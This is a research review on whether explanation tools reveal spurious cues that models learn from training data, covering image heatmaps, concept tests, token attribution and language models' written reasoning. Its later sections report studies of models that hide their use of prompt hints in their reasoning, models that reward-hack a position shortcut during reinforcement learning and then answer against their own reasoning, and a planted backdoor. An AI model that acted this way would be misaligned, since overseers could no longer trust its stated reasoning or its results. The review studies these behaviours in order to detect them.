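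A heatmap will help a user find the tag only if she looks at a picture that has it, asks about the class that went with the tag in training, and realises that the highlighted tag is a fault. If a share $p$ of her pictures have the tag and she looks at $n$ heatmaps, the chance that at least one shows a tagged picture is $1-(1-p)^n$. The copyright tag in PASCAL VOC was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so ten heatmaps of horses would include a tagged one 89% of the time. If the tag were on one picture in 200, ten heatmaps would include a tagged one only 5% of the time, and she would need about 460 for a 90% chance.

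Early evidence suggested that people recognise such a fault once they see it. In their 2016 work on LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier on photos of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. LIME's maps highlighted the snow. After seeing these maps, people trusted the classifier less, and more of them named snow as the likely cue. However, the conditions were favourable, because the snow was in plain view, it filled large patches of the kind that LIME hides and reveals, and some participants had suspected it before they saw any explanation.

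### A tag, stripes and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues set up a harder test with three markers: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The networks learned one of three tasks. The first was to assign hand X-rays to one of five stages of bone development, where the marker appeared with the stage before puberty. The second was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and the third was to tell ten breeds of dog apart. The researchers trained five networks for each condition from different random starts, and used the spurious score to confirm which ones relied on a marker.

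To compare heatmaps, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images look. For a small window of each image, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average value in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The index averages this over all windows, and identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

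The known-marker measure is how closely the faulty model's heatmap of a marked picture matches an ideal heatmap, which gives importance only to the marker. A high value means that the tool works when the examiner has a marked picture. The cause-for-concern measure is how closely the faulty model's heatmap of a clean picture matches a normal model's heatmap of the same picture. A high value is bad here, because an examiner with only clean pictures would see nothing unusual. The false-alarm measure is how closely the two models' heatmaps of a marked picture match. A high value means that the normal model looks faulty too. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap with the ideal heatmap for a faulty model.

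These are the values for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known marker | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map but scored worst on the other measures. Its maps looked much the same whichever model it explained. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type are insensitive to the weights in a network's higher layers, which would explain the similarity.

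On the dog task with plain gradients, the faulty model's maps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map, and the normal model's maps had 0.76. The gap is small but more than three times its standard error. An examiner who compared the two models by this measure would have suspected the normal one.

All four tools did badly on the blur. In hand X-rays, the known-marker values were between 0.13 and 0.21, so the tools failed even on pictures that contained the marker. But the blur figures are less certain than the tag figures, because an appendix table gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison.

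### Does a different heatmap count as a warning?

The cause-for-concern values matter most for an unknown marker. For three of the four tools, they were between 0.32 and 0.42 in all three tasks, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. By the measure's definition, values this low mean that the faulty model's maps looked different on clean pictures. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these values that the tools do not reveal an unknown marker.

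That difference was a warning only if it was larger than the difference between normal networks, since two normal networks trained from different random starts also produce different heatmaps. If their similarity was also around 0.37, the low values have nothing to do with the marker, but if it was 0.8, the marker had changed the maps a great deal. The researchers do not report this comparison, although they had several normal networks and could have made it without training any more.

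Even a real difference in the maps might not help the engineer, because she has no normal model to compare hers with. The difference also might not look suspicious. If the importance moved from one finger bone to another, she would have no reason to think of a hospital tag.

### Concept tests and rankings of training examples

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the examiner supplies. To test for the tag, the examiner collects pictures with and without it, runs them through the network and records the activations (the outputs of the neurons) at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form a vector $v_C$ that points towards "tag". For a picture with activations $a$, the sensitivity of the score $h_k$ for class $k$ is

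$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k(a)\cdot v_C ,$$

which is positive if a small step towards "tag" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity. Any two sets of pictures give some direction, even if they differ only by chance, so Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times and tested whether the result was significant.

When they supplied the tag or the stripes as the concept, TCAV distinguished faulty models from normal ones and raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did. It failed on the blur. They then used only concepts that a radiologist would check in a hand X-ray (the finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist) and found no significant difference between the faulty and normal models. This doesn't prove that there was no difference, but it is the expected result, because TCAV tests only the concepts it is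 given, and an examiner who doesn't suspect a tag has no reason to supply one.

Another approach is to rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a test picture $x_t$ would change if a training picture $x_i$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I(x_t,x_i)=-\nabla_w \ell(x_t)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(x_i).$$

The two gradients show how each picture's loss $\ell$ changes with the weights $w$. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse is used to calculate how the trained model would change if a training picture counted more heavily. A negative value means that the training picture lowers the loss on the test picture. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed them on a linear model trained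 to imitate the original network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

When a test picture had the marker, a larger share of the top-ranked training pictures also had it if the model was faulty. An examiner could notice that, but only after choosing a marked test picture. A common quality check on such rankings made the faulty models look more trustworthy. It measures how many of the top-ranked training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, and the faulty models scored higher. This is probably because all the marked pictures were in one class, so a model that matched markers also matched classes.

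### The study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants to find out what people would conclude. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 knew nothing about the subject. Participants used SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or the predictions alone to judge dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the model might rely on misleading cues. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

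| Tool | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group of participants conclusively rejected the faulty model without being told about the marker, and of the groups that were told, only the one using TCAV did. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools are ineffective at revealing unknown markers and mostly ineffective even for known ones.

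The medians allow a slightly more favourable reading. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. The tools may have made them uneasy without showing them what was wrong. The warning lowered the TCAV group's ratings of both models by one point, leaving the gap unchanged, so it may have made people more suspicious without helping them tell the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. It makes little difference to the engineer, since a rating of 3 would neither stop the model nor show her what to repair.

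### Differences that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human examiner with a trained classifier. For each marker, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to tell faulty networks from normal ones. They then tested it on new pictures and the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

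The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% is no better than guessing. In theory, cross-entropy loss would be a more exact measure. For the best possible classifier, the loss in bits is $1-D_{\mathrm{JS}}$. Here $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if faulty and normal models produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy because their classifiers were usually not good enough for this relation to hold.

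The hardest pictures had no marker and came from classes that had never had one. The table shows the range of accuracy on these pictures across three markers: a square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients heatmap | 59–69% | 98–100% |
| Influential training pictures | 71–86% | 62–84% |
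| Extracted concepts | 58–65% | 56–64% |

On the three-dimensional scenes, a single heatmap of a clean picture from an unrelated class was almost always enough to identify a faulty network. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

They also computed the cause-for-concern measure, which was 0.83 for the corner square in the three-dimensional scenes. That counts as high similarity, yet the classifier separated the same two groups of models with 100% accuracy. In a test with invented heatmaps, the measure was about 0.99 for both ideal maps and pure noise. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues estimate that two images of random noise have a similarity below 0.00023.

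The constants in the SSIM formula can explain such a contradiction. For values between 0 and 1, $c_2$ is usually 0.0009. Two unrelated noise maps with equal averages and a standard deviation of 0.2 have a similarity of about 0.01. If the standard deviation is 0.001, $c_2$ is much larger than the variances and the similarity is about 0.998. A cause-for-concern value therefore depends on how the experimenter scales the heatmaps, and values from different experiments are not comparable.

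The two papers' results are compatible, although their titles seem to disagree, with the first saying that explanations may be ineffective for unknown cues and the second that some may be effective. The people in the first study had no examples of faulty models to learn from, while the classifier in the second had explanations from 70 of them, all with the same marker. That marker was unknown only in that the test pictures did not contain it. An engineer with one suspect network has no such collection, and if she could build one, she would already know which marker to test for.

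It is also unclear what the classifier detected. A perfect marker makes training easier, so the faulty networks may have had larger or smaller gradients everywhere, and the classifier could have learned to recognise that difference. Balanced models would be a useful control. Another would be to train the classifier on networks with the square and test it on networks with the stripe. Success on that test would be a first step towards a detector for markers that nobody has named.

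### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

An examiner who has the training data can use a program to compute a heatmap for every picture in a class and look for unusual groups, without having to choose a marked picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this method, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), to find the four patterns in the horse heatmaps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended it to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

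The program links each heatmap to its neighbours, the heatmaps most similar to it. It uses these links to place the heatmaps as points in a space with few dimensions, where those that share many neighbours are close together, and then divides the points into clusters. It scores each class by how far apart its clusters are compared with the spread inside them. A person looks at the classes with high scores first, because the model seems to classify pictures within them for different reasons.

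In the class "carton", this revealed two watermarks: Chinese characters across the middle of the picture and Latin letters in the bottom right corner. The program also found a watermark in pictures of garbage trucks and, in the class "stole", a cluster of mannequins whose heads had high importance.

A cluster of heatmaps only identifies a candidate cue, however. Anders and colleagues tested each suspected cue by adding it to all the validation pictures and measuring the loss of accuracy. An examiner relying on the heatmaps alone would have reported all three watermarks, but only the Chinese one clearly reduced accuracy. The Latin one had a weak effect. It was small, it also appeared in many other classes, and random cropping may have removed it from most pictures during training. The watermark on the garbage trucks also had little effect, although its heatmaps had formed a distinct cluster.

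A high score was also more reliable than a low one. Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes contained a suspicious cue. In the other two groups it was close to useless, and a few of the lowest-scoring classes also contained one. In "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed swimming trunks, which are a legitimate cue. The third showed bare male torsos, and a person had to recognize that these were the problem.

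Tests with planted markers showed that the method can miss them. In each of ten experiments with handwritten digits, the researchers coloured 20% of the examples of one digit and left the rest white. They trained a network on each set, then coloured every validation picture. For five of the digits, accuracy fell below 30% and the clusters were clearly separate, so the method worked. For the digit 8, the network often mistook coloured digits for eights, but the score was close to zero. For the digit 1, the score was high although colour confused the network much less.

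Anders and colleagues also compared a marker with a backdoor, which is a cue that an attacker adds to pictures of other classes while changing their labels. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the airplanes in CIFAR-10. In another copy of the dataset, they put it on 10% of all pictures and relabelled those pictures as airplanes. An outlier detector applied to the network's activations found the backdoor pictures perfectly but did no better than chance on the marked airplanes. A frog relabelled as an airplane stands out from the rest of the class in a way that a real airplane with a patch does not. The comparison also needs a check that the network trained on the marked airplanes adopted the patch as a cue.

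Clustering whole heatmaps works best when the marker is always in the same place. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) instead splits each heatmap into parts, by dividing a layer's activations into groups of directions that contribute strongly to the output and drawing a separate heatmap for each group. With four groups for "carton", one mostly captured the Chinese watermark. That group distinguished pictures with the watermark from those without it at an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best SpRAy cluster. But Chormai and colleagues already knew about this watermark, so they could identify the right group by looking for it.

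Another way to avoid naming the marker is to cut pictures into segments and treat recurring segments as concepts for TCAV. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step on their markers, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Looking for the marker in the training pictures

Even if a test picture has no marker, the training pictures may show what the model learned. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a network trained to tell sheep from cows, using pictures in which every sheep picture had a red square in the bottom right corner. On ordinary test pictures, the network often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal in one of these pictures, which did not reveal the square.

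The proposed method compares the gradient of the loss on a training picture with the gradient of the loss on the test picture:

$$S(x_i,x_t)=\cos\big(\nabla_w \ell(x_i),\,\nabla_w \ell(x_t)\big).$$

A score near 1 means a training step on one picture would also reduce the loss on the other. The method ranks the training pictures by this score. It then computes how the score changes with each pixel of a highly ranked training picture and draws the result as a heatmap. For the misclassified sheep, the top-ranked pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heatmaps were strongest on the square.

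The ranking contributes little here. Every sheep picture had the square, so any sheep picture near the top of the list would have shown it. The heatmap is the evidence that the square mattered, but it needs a balanced control model to rule out the effect of the square's bright colour. Anyone who looked through the training pictures would have noticed the square without a tool. The method would be more useful for a subtler cue, such as a watermark on 5% of the pictures, because it narrows thousands of training pictures down to a few and points to a place in each.

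Grad-CAM failed on this picture, but in Birchfield's experiment most Grad-CAM maps peaked in the marker's corner even on clean pictures. The sheep classifier was a much larger network that had already been trained on ImageNet, and its result is for a single picture. Whether Grad-CAM can point to a marker that is absent from the picture may therefore depend on the network, and an examiner who doesn't know about the marker can't tell whether it works on theirs.

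### Automated examiners

Several recent tools look for cues with less human help. *Cluster Paths* (2025) planted a coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs, in 90% of the training pictures and grouped the network's internal activations. The groups split almost entirely by patch colour, but someone has to know about the patch to sort the groups by its colour. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced the misleading feature in seven ImageNet classes, each time starting from a picture that contained it.

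*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by looking for features that a network relies on for a class even though they rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the model's output probabilities. It adjusts a written description until the description strongly activates a class, and for "daisy" the result described background vegetation. Both tools searched for cues that had arisen by accident, so there was no list of the actual cues to show what they had missed.

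An experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to a test with a known answer. It used chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. The researchers chose 576 training images that showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 that showed neither. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with X-ray direction, they selected real images without altering them.

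They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It had 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They kept the 120 that best separated the two classes and asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe each one and score how likely it was to be a misleading cue. Claude had no drain labels. They used two versions of the instructions, one about tubes and drains and a more general one about anything that was not evidence of a collapsed lung.

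Both versions gave high scores to features that responded to chest drains. The general version also flagged heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image borders. Fel and colleagues used the flagged features to compute eight directions in the network's activations. These captured nearly all of the direction computed from real drain labels, with an overlap of 0.98, where 1 is complete. Eight random directions out of the 768 available would have an overlap of about 0.1.

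The researchers also used these directions to repair the classifier by penalising its sensitivity to them during training. Accuracy on the worst combination of lung condition and drain was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result when they used the directions from the language model. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so a single patient changes the accuracy by four percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little.

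This is the best evidence here that a tool can find a cue without labelled examples of it, but the search relied partly on knowledge of the cue. Even the general instructions mentioned medical equipment. The researchers computed the directions from 600 X-rays balanced for drains and chose the settings by accuracy on the worst combination of diagnosis and drain status, which also requires drain labels. An examiner who didn't know about the drains might have had no X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains to compare.

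The method also inspects the features available to a classifier, which may not use all of them. The autoencoder described a general-purpose X-ray network, and the 120 features were the ones that best matched the training labels. It therefore took the low accuracy on the worst combination to confirm that the classifier relied on the drain. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders helped with simple misleading features but often failed on data unlike their training data.

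In a blind version of the experiment, one team would choose the cue and another would run the search, using instructions that didn't mention any kind of object. The second team would also receive a data set in which drains were equally common in both classes, without being told which set was which. If the language model flagged drains just as often in the balanced set, it would be listing whatever looks out of place in an X-ray, whether or not it could help a classifier tell the classes apart.

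## What happens when the cue is planted in text or in a language model's training?

A word is either in a sentence or not, so planting a cue in text involves fewer choices than planting one in a picture, where size, brightness and position all matter. The film reviews marked with "text" and "video", which Idahl and colleagues criticised as unnatural, come from *Interpretations are useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019). The network in that paper was an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. It was 56.6% accurate on an unbiased test set, not much better than guessing.

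Two other versions used words that already occur in reviews. In the first, "the" appeared only in one class and "a" only in the other, and accuracy was 57.8%. In the second, "she" marked positive reviews and "he" marked negative ones. Only about 2% of the training sentences contained either pronoun, yet accuracy on test sentences with one was just 64.2%. Accuracy on the remaining test sentences did not change, so overall accuracy would barely have shown the problem.

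Rieger and colleagues then penalised the network for giving importance to the planted words, which raised the three accuracies to 75.4%, 68.2% and 78.0%. They give no figure for a network trained on the original reviews, so it is unclear how much of the loss the penalty recovered.

### Do word-importance methods find the planted words?

For text, the counterpart of a heatmap gives an importance value to each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested whether methods that assign these values rank planted tokens first. They used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. For the planted tokens, they made up new ones that appeared in none of these texts.

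The planted rules were of three kinds. In the single-token rule, one invented token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the token-in-context rule, those two tokens determined the label only if a third was also present. In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens appeared and whichever came first determined the label.

To plant a rule, the researchers copied random examples from the original data, inserted the tokens at random places and set the label by the rule, regardless of what the text said. These copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so a model could not rely on the presence of a single odd token to predict the label.

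This design leaves little doubt that the models used the planted cue. In a test set made entirely of such copies, the sentiment of a review has nothing to do with its label. Models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on this set, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. Accuracy on ordinary test examples fell by 0.6 points or less on average. Idahl and colleagues recommend checking whether a model has adopted a cue by looking for a substantial drop in accuracy on the original data. That check would not have detected these shortcuts, because a model can learn a planted rule alongside the intended one while losing little accuracy on examples without the cue.

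The main score is the share of the $k$ planted tokens that a method places among its top $k$, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap \mathrm{planted}(x)\big|.$$

The table gives this score on the short film reviews for an LSTM and for BERT.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
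| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The methods rank in nearly opposite order on the two networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input works best on the LSTM and worst on BERT, where the gradient's length alone is almost perfect. On the LSTM, the gradient's length finds single tokens but scores about 0.5 on ordered pairs, which is what a method would score if it found only one token of each pair. Testing with only single tokens would therefore have made it look like a good method for both networks.

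Small settings also change the result. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, so the token's gradient is also a list, which the method has to reduce to one value. The list $(3,-3)$ has an average of 0 but a length of about 4.2, so averaging can hide a token with a strong effect. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another study from about the same time found planted single tokens in only 12% to 13% of cases. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, the baseline mattered most. On the long reviews with single tokens, the score was 0.99 when the baseline was the token BERT uses for a hidden word, 0.59 when it was a list of zeros, and 0.28 when it was the token that fills empty space.

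All these figures come from one training run per model, and every scored example contained the planted tokens. Idahl and colleagues, who used "movie" as a decoy, found that the fault was easy to notice in highlighted reviews containing the word but undetectable in the rest. Bastings and colleagues therefore give narrow advice, recommending the length of the gradient for BERT and a simple combination of tokens.

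### Proposing cues and testing them by editing

A developer with a real text classifier has no list of planted tokens. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose cues, then checks which ones a classifier depends on. In the main task, the classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The language model reads training examples without their labels and writes each proposed cue, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. Removing duplicates and running statistical tests reduced 625 proposals to ten cues that correlated with a label in the data.

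A link in the data does not show that the classifier uses it, so the next step is a screening test. Suppose that negation goes with "contradiction". Where the label really is "contradiction", a correct prediction is uninformative, because a sound model and one that relies on negation would both make it. The test therefore uses only examples in which the cue $b$ is present but the true label $y$ is not the cue's usual label $k$, and measures how often the classifier predicts $k$ anyway:

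$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat y = k \mid b = 1,\; y \neq k).$$

It then compares this with the rate when the cue is absent. If the classifier wrongly predicts "contradiction" for 12% of 1,000 such pairs with a negation and 5% of 1,000 without one (invented numbers), the difference is more than five times its standard error, so the cue passes.

These are minority examples that already exist in the data, so the test needs no editing. But sentences with a negation may be harder to classify, which would raise the errors even if the classifier did not treat negation as evidence. All ten cues passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, a related model with different pretraining.

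In the editing step, one language model rewrites an example to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The line of code confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure the change in the classifier's probability for $k$. When the cue was word overlap between the two sentences, removing it lowered the probability of "implies" by an average of 15 percentage points. Nine of the ten cues passed this test for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa.

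The cue that failed the test on both models had the strongest link to its label in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong link between a cue and a label does not guarantee that a model will use it, but the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect, since the cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation words (7.9), which passed the test.

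None of the cues tested on film reviews passed, out of five in one collection and eight in another. The proposed cues were words such as "awful" and "brilliant", and Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because such words express the sentiment itself. The edit also has to preserve the sentiment, so an editor who removes "awful" must leave or add other negative wording. If the prediction then stays the same, the classifier does not depend on that particular word, but it may still depend on negative words in general.

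The reverse problem appears in detecting toxic online comments. All ten cues passed, and the largest effect, a drop of 67 points on BERT, came from insults such as "idiot". Insults are reasonable evidence of toxicity, so a person still has to decide which of the confirmed cues are faults. The method also cannot find cues that can't be written as a line of code, such as topic or style. Planting a few known cues in the training data would show how many of them the method misses.

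### When the explanation is the model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. People read this text as an explanation, but it doesn't score the importance of each input word, so experimenters have no ranking to compare with the planted cue's position. Instead, they check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Most of these experiments put the cue in the prompt, the text a model receives, and do no training. In a marked training set, a white square means nothing until training ties it to a label, whereas a prompt cue such as "a professor thinks the answer is C" already has a meaning the model can use, and may be some evidence that C is correct.

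In an early example from 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues gave models a prompt with worked multiple-choice examples whose options were reordered so that the right answer was always A. According to the summary in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026), the models wrote reasoning that justified A and did not mention the pattern. Biased prompts lowered accuracy by up to 36%.

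Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint in exam questions. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test in March 2026 with 12 open-weight models, asking each of 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. A hint counted as changing the answer if the model chose the hinted answer with it and a different answer without it. Averaged over the hints, this happened in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model.

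The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the five text hints. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any matching keyword as an acknowledgement and sent the remaining cases to three other language models.

| Hint | Cases | Claude's judgement | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
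| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The older rates are therefore poor estimates for current models, and the new ones are specific to the hints and judges used. The rate also depends heavily on the definition of acknowledgement. In the professor's row, the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases Claude did not find that the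 answer depended on the professor's opinion.

In some cases, the model may also have changed its answer by chance, so the hint had no effect to acknowledge. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to position A, produced 186 cases in about 6,000 runs, or 3%. This gives a rough upper limit on chance changes. If 186 of the 650 cases for the first hint in the table (29%) were due to chance, the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. Running each question twice without a hint would directly measure how often answers change by chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects more broadly that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

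Models also often mention the hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young sorted 10,506 cases by where keywords for the hint appeared. They were only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. Young describes this as models suppressing what they had recognised. Much of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since the prompt asked for exactly one option and a short answer has little room for reasons. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

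### Cues planted in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A cue that predicts the reward then has the same role as the white square. According to Young, this kind of training increased the use of hints in the Anthropic study, but the reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that such training can increase reliance on hints without a matching increase in disclosure.

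Mishra and colleagues moved the "always A" pattern from the prompt into training. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for choosing the right option. The right option was always A in one version of the training set and randomly placed in the other. The questions and answers were otherwise identical, so the second version is a balanced control. Only right answers were rewarded, but in the first version a model could get as much reward by always choosing A as by solving the problems.

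On 135 test questions with answers in random positions, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 33% of the time after balanced training and was 67% accurate. After training on the marked set, it chose A 99% of the time and was 26% accurate. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters also chose A 94% of the time after marked training. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems. All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

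After training on the marked set, models often still reasoned to the right result but chose the wrong option. In one published example, the model rejects option A in its reasoning and then selects it. Mishra and colleagues counted such answers. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a language model acting as judge put the share at 6% after balanced training and 66% after training on the marked set. A stricter check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, gave 0% and 19%. Both measures show a clear increase, but its size is uncertain. If a model always chose A, at most about 75% of its answers could count, since A is right for roughly a quarter of the questions.

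Anyone who read only this reasoning would correctly conclude that the model could do the maths, but wrongly conclude that it chose its answer that way. The training schedule may have encouraged the model to choose its answer without using its reasoning. In the first stage, the models gave only a letter, and in the second they gave the answer before the reasoning, so a model could have learned to choose A before its reasoning could affect the choice. Training models from the start to give their reasoning before the answer would test this.

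The bias toward A also spread to other questions. On 50 exam questions from subjects such as biology and logic, the smaller Qwen2.5 model chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the control. On one moral dilemma, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A and never when it was B. Another 200 training steps with random answer positions fixed some models, but two of this model's three runs still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions.

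*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* proposes a test for shortcuts that the reasoning does not mention. It cuts the reasoning off at different points, forces an answer each time, and records the expected reward. If $r(t)$ is the expected reward after a fraction $t$ of the reasoning, the score is the area

$$\int_0^1 r(t)\,dt.$$

If A is always the right answer, a model that always chooses A needs no reasoning and scores 1. A model that has to guess among four options until it has done 80% of the calculation scores $0.8\times0.25+0.2\times1=0.4$. The method did over 65% better than the strongest monitor that read the reasoning, a 72-billion-parameter model. Easy questions also produce high scores, so the score should be compared with that of a model trained without the shortcut.

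A cue can also affect what a model does before it answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half mathematical. In one experiment, every factual question began with a line that looked like a source label from a web index. After training, they added the same line to school maths problems, where searching is useless. The model searched on 40.1% of the problems with the line and 0.9% without it. For a model trained without the cue, the difference was 1.4 percentage points.

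They varied the strength of the link for another cue, an instruction about the answer's format. The table gives the percentage-point rise in needless searches when this instruction appeared.

| Share of marked training questions that were factual | Harder maths problems | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
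| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold between 70% and 80%. Each row comes from one training run of 30 steps, so the sharp drop could be partly luck. Relying on the cue was never necessary, because the question itself shows whether it is about maths.

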